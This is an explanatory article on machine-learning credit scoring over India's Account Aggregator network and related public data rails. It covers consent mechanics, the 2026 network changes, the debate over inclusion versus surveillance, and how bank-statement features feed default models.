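# AI lending on India's public data rails: credit access, surveillance and consent

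## How a loan runs on India's public data rails

Over the past decade, India has built shared digital systems that confirm people's identities, move their money and carry their financial records between institutions. Such systems, which the state runs or regulates and many firms may connect to, are generally called digital public infrastructure. Lenders now use them heavily. A shopkeeper who applies for ₹100,000 (a little over US$1,000) through a phone app can now send the lender months of bank records in a few minutes. A machine-learning model trained on earlier borrowers can then estimate from those records whether the shopkeeper will repay, and the lender uses that estimate to decide whether to lend, how much and at what price.

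Supporters of lending on India's public data rails see it as a way to reach people who have neither collateral nor a credit history, while critics object that lenders accumulate intimate records of people who are in no position to refuse. Both arguments are hard to judge without knowing how the system works.

### The records and who keeps them

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is India's instant payment system. It moves money between accounts at different banks, from any participating app, once the payer enters a PIN. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI, the central bank) and the banks' association, launched UPI in 2016 and still runs it. In July 2026 it handled 23.66 billion transactions worth about ₹29.9 trillion, its highest monthly volume up to then, according to ISAS (2026), the Institute of South Asian Studies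 in Singapore. That comes to roughly ₹1,260 a payment, so the system records groceries and bus fares as well as rent. Most UPI payments go from one bank account to another and appear on both accounts' statements, which is where lenders mostly see them.

GST records are the returns that businesses file under the Goods and Services Tax, which replaced various central and state taxes on 1 July 2017. The Goods and Services Tax Network, a government-owned company, operates the filing portal. The two returns that matter to lenders are GSTR-1, in which a business lists its sales, and GSTR-3B, a monthly or quarterly summary of sales, credits and tax due. A business that inflates its sales on these forms owes more tax, so lenders have some reason to believe the figures. Many of the smallest traders fall below the registration threshold and file nothing.

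An Account Aggregator is a private company, licensed by the RBI, that moves a customer's financial data between institutions when the customer agrees and does not keep the data. The RBI issued the rules on 2 September 2016 and has licensed seventeen companies, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*. The service opened to the public on 2 September 2021, according to Natarajan, writing for the Indian think tank IMPRI. The institution that holds the records, such as a bank, is the data provider (Indian rules call it a Financial Information Provider). The institution that receives them, here usually a lender, is the data user (a Financial Information User). Any data user must be regulated by a financial regulator, so an unlicensed loan app cannot join in its own name.

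Reserve Bank Information Technology (ReBIT), a subsidiary of the RBI, publishes the network's technical standards. Sahamati, the industry body, sets common terms for the members, and in June 2026 the RBI recognised it as the network's self-regulatory organisation. Much of the published data on aggregators comes from Sahamati, which exists to promote them.

### One application, step by step

Suppose the shopkeeper keeps her account at a large public-sector bank and applies to a licensed non-bank lender. Her request for ₹100,000 is close to the average of ₹97,312 for loans that used aggregator data between April and September 2025, according to Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined*, a half-yearly report that draws on a survey of 16 lenders.

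The lender will probably start with the applicant's credit bureau file, the record of her past loans. That is often enough for a small personal loan. Sahamati reports that non-bank lenders turn to bank data when an applicant wants a bigger loan than the other records support, or does not qualify on them. Lenders therefore tend to request bank records from people whose loans depend on sharing them.

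If the lender wants the shopkeeper's bank records, its software sends an aggregator a request stating which records the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. She deals with the aggregator in its own app or on a screen inside the lender's app, and registers if she has not done so before. The aggregator asks banks whether they hold accounts under her mobile number, and the banks then check a second detail, either her tax number or her date of birth. She picks the accounts to link, and approves or rejects the request.

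Once she approves, the aggregator creates a consent artefact, the machine-readable record of what she agreed to share and on what terms. It signs the artefact digitally and sends it to her bank. According to Sahamati's *FAQ*, the aggregator must confirm the customer's identity by more than one method, while the bank confirms only that the message comes from a genuine aggregator and that nobody has altered it. The bank does not ask the shopkeeper whether she agreed, so it would have little means of noticing if an aggregator made a mistake at this stage.

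Her bank now encrypts the records and sends them through the aggregator to the lender, whose software decrypts them. Lenders use the data in different ways. L&T Finance, a large non-bank lender, feeds it directly into underwriting systems that use machine learning, and about 70% of its two-wheeler loan applications now arrive with bank data from an aggregator. Such a system typically reduces the statement to measures such as average balance or the regularity of income, and combines them with the bureau file to estimate the risk of default. The lender then applies its own rules to the estimate to refuse the loan or set its amount and interest rate.

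If the lender approves the loan, the RBI requires it to show the annual cost in a standard statement of key facts before the borrower signs. The lender must generally pay the money straight into the borrower's bank account, not through the app that found the customer. The main exception is loans for goods, where the money goes to the seller. Loans for phones, appliances and similar goods made up nearly half of the loans by number in Sahamati's survey. Natarajan writes that lenders report that the time from application to payout has fallen from weeks to days.

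Repayment also runs on payment rails. When the shopkeeper signs, she approves a standing instruction through either UPI AutoPay or the older bank-to-bank clearing system, both run by the National Payments Corporation. On each due date the lender requests a debit, and her bank pays it without asking her again. If her balance is too low, the debit fails. By then the lender may also have permission to keep viewing her account. Of the 16 lenders in the survey, 12 used aggregator data to monitor loans after payout and seven used it in collection.

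### Why the aggregator cannot read the file and the lender can

Every transfer passes through the aggregator, so the sender and recipient, even with no prior contact, must be able to establish a shared secret without the aggregator learning it. ReBIT's standard uses a Diffie–Hellman key exchange for this, a 1970s technique that also protects ordinary web browsing.

The key exchange uses an elliptic curve, a set of points on which a computer can easily multiply a point by a large number, but no ordinary computer can undo the multiplication. Both sides start from the same public point, *G*. The lender's software picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG* with its request. The bank's software picks a secret number *b*, multiplies *aG* by it to get *abG*, and derives an encryption key from the result. It encrypts the statement with that key and returns the encrypted file with *bG*. The lender's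 software multiplies *bG* by *a* to get the same *abG*, derives the same key and decrypts the file. The aggregator handles *aG* and *bG* but knows neither *a* nor *b*, and it cannot compute *abG* from them. Both sides pick new secret numbers for each exchange, so an old key cannot decrypt later files.

The aggregator still has to know who the customer is, which accounts she has linked, and which lender asked for her data, when and for what purpose, because it writes all that into the consent artefact. It does not learn her balance or whom she pays.

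Once decrypted, the statement is an ordinary file on the lender's or a contractor's systems, and the lender can read all of it. Encryption no longer protects the file, so any remaining limits on copying or reusing it come from law and contract.

### Two newer layers for lenders

An aggregator can carry only what its data providers hold, and many useful records are held elsewhere. To decide how much to lend for a crop, for example, a lender may want proof of who owns the field, but each Indian state keeps land records in its own way. The Unified Lending Interface (ULI) gives lenders one standard set of connections to land registries, identity checks, satellite data on crops, dairy cooperatives' payment records and other sources, so that each lender integrates only once. It can also carry aggregator data. A dairy farmer with few bank transactions might then be able to borrow based on her record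 of milk deliveries. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of the RBI, began piloting the system in August 2023, and it took its present name in 2024.

The Open Credit Enablement Network (OCEN) is a set of common formats for messages between borrowers and lenders. iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group whose members also worked on UPI, introduced it in 2020. OCEN has no app of its own, but a marketplace or bookkeeping service that a small business already uses can act as the business's agent, sending one loan application to several lenders and bringing back their offers. The formats also cover payout and repayment. GeM Sahay, an early service built on OCEN, let small suppliers on the government's procurement portal borrow against purchase orders they had won.

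The shopkeeper's loan needs neither of them. They matter mainly for borrowers whose best evidence is not in a bank account, or who would otherwise deal with only one lender.

### The size of the network

On 30 October 2026 the aggregator network had 177 data providers, 1,212 data users and 16 working aggregators, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). Since 2021 it had carried more than 7 billion data shares under 620 million consents, or about eleven shares per consent, since one approval can cover repeated fetches. The network now carries more than 295 million data shares a month, according to Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026).

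Customers had linked 338.04 million accounts by October, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*, up from 119.57 million at the end of 2024, according to Sahamati's *Pragati Session on AA 360* (2025). One customer may link several accounts, so these figures don't show how many people have linked one. Officials often cite the 2.8 billion or more accounts that data providers have made available for sharing. Natarajan objects that this figure measures the banks' technical work and is a poor measure of use. The objection is fair, because only about 12% of the available accounts are linked, up from just under 10% in March 2026.

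Monthly consents doubled from 10.3 million in December 2024 to 20.8 million in December 2025, but some of the apparent growth came from a leading aggregator whose numbers Sahamati only began including in May 2025.

Sahamati (2025) calculated that retail and small-business loans made up around 74% of all the consents that had led to a data transfer, and that most of the rest came from the securities industry. Five lenders accounted for 62.9% of lending consents between April and September 2025, and twenty for 86.6%, so most of the 1,212 data users made up a very small share.

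Non-bank lenders did 92.7% of the borrowing-related data fetching in those six months. This is because a bank can already see its own customers' accounts, while a non-bank lender sees nothing until the applicant shares it. The aggregator removes much of that disadvantage. Banks have since caught up by value, partly because they make larger loans. They supplied 47.3% of the value of aggregator-based lending between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Powers ₹3.82 Lakh Crore in Credit* (2026).

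Lenders still collect bank statements in the older ways, by asking for PDFs, which applicants can doctor, or for applicants' net-banking passwords. One technology firm gave Sahamati a rough breakdown for retail loans. Before aggregators, 60% of bank statements came as PDFs or scans and 40% through net-banking logins. Now 47% come as PDFs or scans, 16% through net-banking logins and 37% through aggregators. Sahamati calls these figures directional, and they cover only one firm's business, but they suggest that lenders get most bank statements without using an aggregator.

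### What changed on 1 December 2026

The network was due to change in two ways on the same day. One of the changes clearly happened.

The first was interoperability. Until now, an aggregator could help a customer only if it was connected to both her bank and her lender. Lenders had to strike a deal with each aggregator separately, so many worked with only a few, and if the shopkeeper's bank had no link to her lender's aggregator, her application stalled. Business Today's *RBI’s Account Aggregator interoperability reform* (2026) describes how customers often had to register with several aggregators as a result. Under interoperability, the shopkeeper registers with one, and her records can travel through any of them.

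RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra announced on 7 October 2026 that account aggregators would become interoperable from the end of December, The New Indian Express reported in *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026). In late November ReBIT emailed participants that the deadline was now 1 December. Business Standard's source said some aggregators had asked for this because the new pricing would start that day, and a gap between the dates could have favoured the larger firms. Sahamati's chief executive, B. G. Mahesh, said the two changes were unconnected. Mahesh expected participants to finish testing by 1 December and go live after that, while Nikhil Kurhe, head of the data firm Finarkein, warned that some larger banks would need longer. On 1 December Business Standard still reported that interoperability would take effect during the month. The deadline seems to have marked the start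 of a gradual rollout, and a borrower at a slow bank may not notice any difference for some time.

The common price for data took effect on 1 December, a month later than planned, as both Business Standard and IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026) confirm. Sahamati had been working towards it for three years. Sahamati (2023) argued that fetching data cost lenders next to nothing while the requests put the banks' core computer systems under "duress". Banks had to build and run the systems that sent the data at their own expense, and earned nothing from them.

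Under the new terms, a lender pays a fee for each successful fetch from an account, on a published scale that is the same for every lender. It pays one bill to its aggregator, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the bank and to Sahamati. A bank earns its share only if enough of its fetches succeed in the month. The threshold began at 80% and will rise, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (2026). This threshold could matter as much to borrowers as the fee does. Sahamati put fulfilment at 65–70% in 2025, up from 35–40% earlier, so roughly one attempt in three still failed. That rate may not measure quite the same thing as the banks' monthly test, but both concern how often data requests fail.

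Technology service providers, the unregulated firms that many lenders have paid to connect them to the network, get no share of the fee and expect thinner margins. The rules forbid charging customers directly, but a lender could presumably recover the cost through its interest rate. A charge on every fetch also gives lenders some reason to check accounts less often. For now the fee scale covers only deposit accounts, and Sahamati plans separate prices for other kinds of record.

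### Bank statements do nearly all the work

By the end of 2024 the network could carry sixteen kinds of record, including mutual funds, shares, insurance policies, pension balances and the two GST returns. In practice it carries mostly bank statements. Sahamati reports that 97.6% of the accounts customers linked between April and September 2025 were bank accounts and deposits. Securities and investments made up 2.33%, and tax returns rounded to 0.00%.

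All 16 lenders in the survey used deposit data to decide on loans. One also used GST data, and none used data on shares or mutual funds. These lenders accounted for 63.6% of all lending consents in the period, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the sample.

When Sahamati asked 20 lenders which other records would help, 19 chose GST returns. They complain that the available version covers a business's sales but not its purchases, so they cannot tell whether its margins are healthy. Sahamati wants the tax network to add purchase records and live invoice data, and to remove a five-minute queue for applicants. Little had changed a year later. *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026), a Sahamati press release from September, still listed GST among the data sources to come, although the returns had formally been live since 2024.

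The survey counts only GST data that arrives through an aggregator. A lender can also ask a business to upload its returns or authorise a download from the tax portal, so one in 16 understates the part GST records play in Indian small-business lending. On the aggregator network, though, a small firm has to show its trade through its bank account, and not every account is covered. At the end of 2024 the network carried single-holder savings accounts and sole proprietors' current accounts, but not joint accounts or those of partnerships and companies. Lenders told Sahamati that they struggled to find accounts that were clearly for business, and that this was one of the main reasons even the leading users fetched aggregator data for only about half of their unsecured business loans.

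## Three views of lending on shared payment and tax records

Lenders on the network rely almost entirely on bank statements, so they mainly learn who paid the applicant and whom the applicant paid. People who have studied the system disagree over whether lenders should have that information, and on what terms.

The inclusion view, held by much of the industry and many development economists, is that lenders turn poor people away because they know too little about them, and that shared records solve this. The surveillance view, held by digital rights researchers, is that people who need money cannot really refuse to hand over their records, and that the records give lenders lasting power over borrowers. The regulated-consent view, held by regulators and the designers of the consent system, is that lenders will get the data one way or another, so they should get it through a channel with rules.

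Few people hold only one of these views. The policy paper that set out the consent system also makes a full case for inclusion, and one of the system's most thorough critics thinks the system is better than what came before.

### The inclusion view: lenders refuse people they cannot assess

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, is probably the most prominent advocate of lending on shared records. He told an industry summit in October 2026 that Indian lenders had historically lent against what people own, which excludes anyone who owns nothing. Such people "get access to credit by monetizing the data streams", according to webindia123's *Nilekani calls for wider use of financial data* (2026).

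The argument starts from the difficulty lenders have in telling safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose 100 shopkeepers submit loan applications that look the same, but half of them have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half a 75% chance. The lender pays 10% for its money and recovers nothing after a default. Because it cannot tell the two halves apart and expects 85% to repay on average, it must charge everyone about 29% to break even (1.10 divided by 0.85 is about 1.29). The safer shopkeepers would pay only about 16% if the lender could recognise them, and many will decide that 29% is too much. If the safer shopkeepers leave, the lender must charge the rest about 47% to break even, and it may prefer to lend to nobody. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can lead a lender to turn away a good borrower without any prejudice or mistake.

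If bank statements let the lender tell the two halves apart, it can lend to the safer shopkeepers at 16%. But the riskier half, who could have borrowed at 29% when the lender couldn't distinguish them, now face 47% or a refusal. Better information helps the people whose records look good, and supporters of the inclusion view have less to say about everyone else.

In August 2020, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (DEPA), a draft prepared by volunteers from iSPIRT. DEPA observed that millions of Indians were becoming "data-rich" before they became rich in any other way. Shop owners, farmers and gig workers were leaving digital trails for the first time. The number of businesses registered for indirect tax had grown from about 6.5 million in 2015–16 to around 10 million.

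The drafters contrasted these trails with a large shortage of credit. They reported that 92% of small businesses had no access to formal credit even before the pandemic, and estimated the gap at ₹20–25 trillion. These figures include businesses that lack formal loans for any reason. Some owners never applied, and even a perfectly informed lender would refuse some of the rest. Missing information therefore accounts for only part of the gap, and nobody knows how large that part is.

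*India's data-sharing model can help unlock credit for the 'last billion'* (Banerjee and Saxena, 2025) describes the kind of borrower supporters have in mind. Shankari, a smallholder in Uttar Pradesh, sells vegetables at a profit and takes payment through UPI. Until recently she had no easy way to show lenders her payment history, so they saw her as high risk, and she could not buy equipment or hire help at harvest time. Banerjee and Saxena work for Accion, a non-profit that promotes financial inclusion, and they naturally chose a farmer whose records help her.

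Cost matters as well as information, because checking an applicant costs about the same whatever the size of the loan, so the smallest loans are the hardest to make profitable. Raghavan and Singh, in *Building safe consumer data infrastructure in India*, cite a 2008 government committee's figures for loans of up to ₹25,000, on which processing cost one public bank 12.95% of the amount lent and a private bank 8.62%. On a loan of ₹20,000, that is ₹2,590 or ₹1,724 before any defaults. Gathering data accounts for part of this. Snapmint, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, said that checking a customer cost it ₹440 by hand and ₹90–110 with aggregator data, according to Hariharan (2022) in *How India is Reimagining Consent to Empower People*. On a purchase of ₹5,000, the cost of the check falls from nearly 9% of the price to about 2%. Reserve Bank of India staff also write, in *Digitilisation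 and Financial Innovation*, that cheaper loan processing can help lenders extend their reach.

Raghavan and Singh, who wrote their article while at the Indian research group Dvara Research, argue that the borrower gains only if the lender passes on the saving or uses the data to offer a more suitable loan. Enthusiasts tend to leave out this condition.

The rest of the case concerns competition. As long as only a shopkeeper's own bank can see her takings, it is the only lender that can judge her properly, and it has little reason to offer her its best price. If she can take her records elsewhere, the bank loses this advantage. Sahamati argues that lenders will then compete on speed and service, and the DEPA drafters likewise expected that merely holding a customer's data would no longer give a lender an advantage. The drafters also wanted a rule of reciprocity, under which any institution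 that draws data from the network has to supply data to it.

So far the new competition involves fairly few firms, although the five largest users' share of lending consents fell from 71.6% to 62.9% in a year.

Lenders who use the system think it works. In Sahamati's survey, 17 of 19 said aggregator data had at least moderately improved their ability to judge applicants, and eight of nine expected loans made with it to perform better than others. Sahamati collected these answers through emailed questionnaires and WhatsApp polls of firms that had already chosen to use aggregators. Default records would be better evidence than these opinions.

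Nilekani estimates that the network reaches about 20% of Indian adults and wants it to pass 50% within two to three years. Reaching street vendors, self-help groups and the smallest businesses would mean adding income tax records, provident fund data, small savings and utility payments, until "every use case, everything is using AA for every category of people". People who think lenders refuse applicants for lack of information expect each new source to reduce refusals, while critics of the system worry about how much of a person's life the records would cover.

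### The surveillance view: an applicant who needs money cannot bargain

The most developed version of this criticism comes from the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian feminist research group. In a 2020 paper, Anja Kovacs and Tripti Jain objected to treating personal data as a resource, like oil, that its owner can trade. Decisions based on data affect people's bodies. When a machine fails to read a person's fingerprints, for instance, a family can go without food rations it is legally entitled to. Kovacs and Jain concluded that consent to sharing data should meet the same standards as consent over one's body, and drew six principles from feminist writing on sexual consent.

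Jain (2021), in *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*, then measured the aggregator system against the six. Jain interviewed eleven people between November 2020 and January 2021, several of whom had designed the system or ran aggregators. The results, which Jain, in *Strengthening the account aggregator ecosystem*, sets out in shorter form, were mixed:

| Principle | What Jain found |
|---|---|
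| Consent depends on a person's circumstances as well as her will | Rules bind aggregators tightly and lenders loosely, so a customer has little protection from what a lender does with her data |
| The person must actively say yes | Aggregators log every yes, which is an advance, but lenders may fix the terms for a loan beforehand |
| Consent covers one act and can change | Customers can pause or withdraw consent, but cannot inspect or correct the records before they go |
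| Consent is a conversation | The customer can answer only yes or no, and has nobody to ask |
| Both sides can negotiate | Lenders write the terms |
| Nobody consents under pressure | The early apps assumed a customer who could read and had a smartphone and her own phone number |

Some of this is now out of date, because Jain was studying a system that had barely opened. The complaint about bargaining has held up better. India passed a data protection law in 2023 and the government issued the rules under it in November 2025, as Sahamati notes. Sahamati has also set upper limits on what a lender may ask for in a given use. In 2025 it was developing a way for people who cannot read to give consent by voice, according to its *AA Ecosystem Overview* (2025).

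Jain describes four kinds of permission. A lender can ask to view records, store them, check a fact the applicant has stated, or receive a stream of new transactions until the consent expires. Srikanth L, a technologist whom Jain interviewed, argued that large lenders could all demand storage even when viewing or checking would be enough, so an applicant who disliked those terms would gain nothing by trying another lender. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer, and Krishna Prasad, the founder of the aggregator Onemoney, expected competition to prevent this by turning lending into a buyers' market. Jain was unconvinced, noting that regulators had also hoped for many competing apps on UPI, but two firms held about 79% of the market by 2021.

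Raghavan and Singh reach a similar conclusion without using feminist theory. A customer who must accept a firm's terms or go without the service faces a "false choice". People also tend to give an immediate gain too much weight compared with a distant, uncertain harm. A shopkeeper who needs a loan to pay a supplier tomorrow will give little thought to what the lender might do with her statement next year.

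The problem gets worse if the inclusion view's reasoning is right. If shopkeepers with healthy accounts share their statements to get the 16% loan, lenders will start to suspect that those who refuse are hiding something. Even a shopkeeper with nothing to hide then pays more to borrow if she keeps her records private.

Jain's interviews don't fully support this picture. In 2021 customers could refuse to use an aggregator without penalty, because lenders accepted records in many other ways. That finding rests mainly on what three people from aggregator firms said, and it covers only refusing to use an aggregator, which is much easier than refusing to share bank records at all. Borrowers may also see the exchange as fair. Applicants who shared their statements did so mostly to get a larger loan or a better rate, according to *Convenience drives rapid adoption of account aggregators in India*,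 an article by CGAP, the World Bank's partner group on financial inclusion, based on its own surveys.

Critics' second concern is that lenders, who once looked at three or six months of statements before deciding on a loan, can now keep looking afterwards. The industry openly regards this as progress. Sahamati writes that lenders are moving from one-time checks towards "a more continuous understanding of borrower behaviour". The network's ratio of about eleven data shares per consent fits this description, although not all shares go to lenders and some consents cover several accounts.

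Jain calls the data collected by such watching "behavioural surplus", a term from Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about the business of personal data. It means data that a firm gathers to predict and steer what people do, beyond what it needs to serve them. A year of payments might show how often someone buys alcohol or cigarettes, Jain writes, and an insurer could raise her premium because of it. The rules forbid data users to use records for purposes outside the consent, but Jain found no technical or regulatory way to check whether they comply.

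Critics worry most that lenders will use this monitoring to collect debts, and much of the evidence again comes from the lenders themselves. L&T Finance runs continuous monitoring on a system it calls Nostradamus, and an executive there credits it with "earlier delinquency detection and more targeted collections". Aye Finance, which lends to very small businesses and receives aggregator data from nearly 60% of its new customers, expects the data to improve its "collection strategies". Borrowers who fall behind are already in a weak position, and a lender that can see when money reaches their accounts can demand payment the same day.

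The same information could also help her, because a lender that notices a bad month early can offer to reschedule before she misses a payment. Tata Capital says it wants to use aggregator data to fit repayments on education loans to borrowers' circumstances. Lenders are less sure that the data helps them manage existing loans than that it helps them judge applicants. Only five of the 16 in Sahamati's survey reported a significant improvement in managing risk after payout, and one reported none.

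Another criticism draws on the idea of predatory inclusion. Scholars of race and debt in the United States use the term for what happens when people whom a market has long shut out finally get in, on terms that take away much of the benefit. A standard example is the government-insured mortgages that lenders sold to Black families from the late 1960s, often on run-down houses that many of the families then lost. By the same reasoning, a loan in India can harm a borrower even if she consents freely and the lender has judged her correctly. A lending model estimates whether she will repay, but not whether she will do so by cutting back on food or borrowing from someone else.

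Snapmint reports that once customers could prove their income through an aggregator, the share who completed the income check rose from 7–10% to 35–45%. Average credit limits rose by 55% and the average order by 27%. Supporters of inclusion see people with real incomes who can finally buy what they can afford, while critics see shoppers whose debts have grown and whose incomes have not.

Critics of fintech-led development, the strategy of reducing poverty by expanding digital finance, particularly object to monetising data streams. They ask who gets the money when governments, donors and technology firms treat poor people's payment trails as an asset. The DEPA drafters had already addressed this question. They wrote that they did not mind companies gaining from people's data, and that "the problem is that individuals and small firms do not benefit". Donors are involved, since Accion and the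 Gates Foundation are Sahamati's partners on voice consent. But philanthropic money has also paid for criticism, including Jain's paper, which had a grant from Omidyar Network.

### The regulated-consent view: the data will move anyway

Supporters of this view begin with what lenders did before aggregators. In a practice known as screen scraping, an applicant might give a lender or its contractor her net-banking username and password, and software would log in as her and copy what it found. The software can see everything she can for as long as the password works, and her bank may be unable to tell the software from her. Some loan apps instead ask for access to her text messages, because Indian banks send one after most transactions. She can also upload her bank statement as a PDF, which gives the lender every line of it.

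The DEPA drafters thought that if nothing changed, people would be left with these methods as their data multiplied. At best, the data would stay locked up with the banks and technology companies that held it. At worst, others would misuse it without people's knowledge. The drafters mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns.

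Their alternative was a standard form of consent with six properties, abbreviated as ORGANS. It uses open standards, so every institution handles consent in the same way. It is revocable, so a customer can withdraw it, and granular, so it specifies which data are shared and for how long. It is auditable because machines log it, everyone involved gets notice, and the system is secure by design. Each property addresses a fault in the older methods. A customer can't give a scraper access to only part of her account or see a log of the scraper's visits, and she has to change her password to cut it off.

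The drafters also separated the firm that asks for the customer's consent from the firm that wants her data. They criticised Britain's Open Banking system for letting one company fill both roles. They argued that an independent consent manager would have incentives closer to the customer's and would compete to protect her from bad or excessive requests.

The incentives have turned out to be weaker than that. Lenders pay aggregators for successful data fetches, so an aggregator earns nothing when a customer refuses. One that warned customers about excessive requests would lose fees and perhaps the lender's business. Saurabh Punjwani, one of the system's architects, acknowledged to Jain that the system had no good way to stop a lender and a consent manager from colluding to collect too much data. Hariharan, who admires the design, reported in 2022 that some aggregators had offered lenders data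 bundled with analysis by an affiliated company, and saw a possible conflict of interest.

When the Reserve Bank announced account aggregators in 2015, it envisioned a service that would let people see all their accounts in one format. By the final rules of September 2016, the aggregator's role was to manage consent and carry data. According to Jain, the rules limit each request to a stated purpose and period, let the aggregator hold the encrypted data for no more than 72 hours, and bar it from any other business. The customer can pause or withdraw her consent. Kamya Chandra, who co-wrote the DEPA paper, told Jain that the central bank was mostly concerned with preventing financial crises, so the job of spreading the system fell to others. Inclusion therefore does not seem to have been the bank's main motive.

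Supporters disagree about how much of the protection comes from consent. The DEPA drafters wrote that "while consent cannot be the only backstop, it is a powerful first step". They wanted institutions to remain responsible for the data, and to pay penalties for misusing it, whatever the customer had agreed to. Hariharan goes further and compares privacy laws to the rules of the road, which the aggregator system "enforces". That claim is too strong, because the system enforces the rules only until the lender decrypts the file, and the misuse that critics fear happens afterwards.

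Raghavan and Singh share the drafters' caution and call consent necessary but insufficient. Jain largely agrees, and recommends changes that would strengthen the system while keeping it in place. Jain wants the Reserve Bank to define what each kind of data user may collect and for how long, lenders to log whom they share data with, and customers to see their records before they are shared. Business Standard's *Seamless credit network* (2026), an editorial supporting the network, similarly calls for independent security audits and a working complaints process. Jain and the regulators therefore disagree less about what the rules should be than about whether rules will change what lenders do. Such rules would not satisfy someone who objects to the loans themselves.

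### How far aggregators have replaced passwords and PDFs

The regulated-consent view holds only if the new channel replaces the old ones, because people share more data if lenders use both.

Sahamati writes that aggregators have "already displaced net-banking scraping". The evidence is a single technology firm's breakdown, in which the share of bank statements obtained through logins fell from 40% to 16%. Aggregators gained 37 percentage points, 24 from logins and 13 from documents. If that is right, most of their gain came from the method that exposes customers most, which is what the system's designers would want. But about one statement in six still comes through a login, so "displaced" overstates the change.

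The figures also have weaknesses that affect the argument. The firm is unnamed, and Sahamati gives no dates for "before" and no count of statements. The firm's clients may have taken up aggregators faster than other lenders. The figures are also shares, so they are a poor guide to how many people still give out their passwords. If lenders now collect more than two and a half times as many statements, the number of logins has gone up. The breakdown leaves out text messages, so a lender could take a statement through an aggregator and also read the applicant's messages without changing the figures.

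Borrowers still seem to upload documents mainly because of who sells the loan. Sahamati estimates that aggregator use at leading lenders is 65–80% for personal loans, which people often take out on a phone. It is 35–40% for car loans and 10–15% for two-wheeler loans, because dealers handle the application and prefer paper documents. L&T Finance's rate for two-wheelers is 70%, which suggests that a determined lender can change this. Builders and sales agents for home loans also find it easier to collect documents by hand, although aggregator use there is already about 60%. Until these sellers change how they collect documents, many borrowers will never reach the consent screen on which the argument depends.

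### What the three views disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy a loan is worth, but much of it is about facts that someone could in principle establish.

The inclusion view depends on shared records bringing loans to people who would not otherwise have got them. According to Sahamati, new-to-credit borrowers took 18.2% of aggregator-based loans by number at participating lenders, but that does not show how many would have got a loan anyway. The view also depends on these borrowers being better off a year or two later, which critics of predatory inclusion doubt. Because shared records can also count against applicants, it matters how many lose out and whether those records are accurate.

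If the surveillance view is right, applicants who don't consent to share their records will get worse loans or none. Matthan and Prasad predicted that competition would protect them. Comparing similar applicants who did and did not share their records would do much to settle the question.

The regulated-consent view works only if lenders use the records they receive solely for the stated purpose, and someone checks that they do and punishes those who don't. Its supporters also have to show that the state respects the same limits. Hariharan concedes that digital public infrastructure raises fears of governments tracking their citizens and offers consent networks as part of the remedy, but that remedy works only if officials need the citizen's consent too.

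Most lenders in Sahamati's survey can still see a borrower's account once she is in debt. When her balance falls, they might offer her more time or try to collect before anyone else does.

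## What transaction records tell a lending model

A bank statement helps a lender predict who will repay, as both supporters and critics of lending on shared records assume. How much it adds to an ordinary credit file varies from almost nothing to a great deal, depending partly on the borrowers and partly on how the lender's software turns a list of payments into a few numbers.

### From bank entries to features

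A bank statement lists dates, amounts, balances and short descriptions, and every bank words the descriptions differently. Before a model can use the statement, software has to work out what each entry was for. The entry for a UPI transfer usually includes the other party's name, but often doesn't show whether the money was for a sale, a loan or a gift.

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, describe how they processed American borrowers' transaction records. Both work with FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests new kinds of data for lending. A data company had already sorted the records into 64 categories, such as salary, rent and loan payment. Transfers between a person's own accounts would inflate their income, so Zhao and Cochran removed them by looking for equal debits and credits within three days of each other. They treated payments above $50 as recurring if at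 least three similar ones came at regular intervals within three months. To find bounced payments, they searched the descriptions for phrases such as "NSF FEE" (NSF stands for non-sufficient funds). They counted the days on which payments bounced rather than the number of charges, because some banks retry a failed payment more often than others.

At least one business lender, Slope, now uses a large language model to label transactions. *CADENCE* (2026) describes how Slope fine-tuned the model and used it to label about 47 million transactions with a standard name for the other party, a category and subcategory and, where possible, the payment method. A separate model then uses the labelled history to forecast each business's next payments. Most of the other parties appear in only a few customers' records, so a system trained only on those records has little information for classifying an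 unfamiliar name. A language model is more likely to recognise a wholesaler or a moneylender because its training included a great deal of ordinary text.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) automates the whole process for small firms in Malaysia, from extracting bank statement entries to scoring the firm, but still computes the score with logistic regression and other standard methods. Nobody can check 47 million labels by hand, so a consistent mistake could affect many applications before anyone noticed.

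Software then calculates features, the numbers that a model uses to predict default. Zhao and Cochran built 1,976, covering periods from 30 days to a year. One divides the account balance by a typical month's spending. A shopkeeper who has ₹40,000 and usually spends ₹80,000 a month could last about two weeks without new income. Her lowest balance shows how close she has come to running out of money, and bounced payments show when she did. Regular debits of the same amount suggest rent or loan instalments, including instalments to lenders who don't report to a credit bureau. Comparing these debits with her income gives some idea of whether she can afford another instalment. Many of these features overlap, and Zhao and Cochran's simpler models typically used only 10 to 20.

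### From features to a decision

A lender trains its model on past loans, using data about each borrower from before the loan and a record of what happened afterwards. Zhao and Cochran counted a loan as a default if, within 12 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the loan or seized the collateral. Training finds the formula that best separates defaults from other loans.

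The traditional formula is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the borrower defaults and the chance that she doesn't. In an invented model with only one feature, *S*, the share of the last 12 months in which more money came into the account than went out, training might give log-odds of −1 − 2*S*. A borrower with no surplus months would have a 27% chance of default, and one with twelve would have a 5% chance. The lender in this example refuses anyone above 12%.

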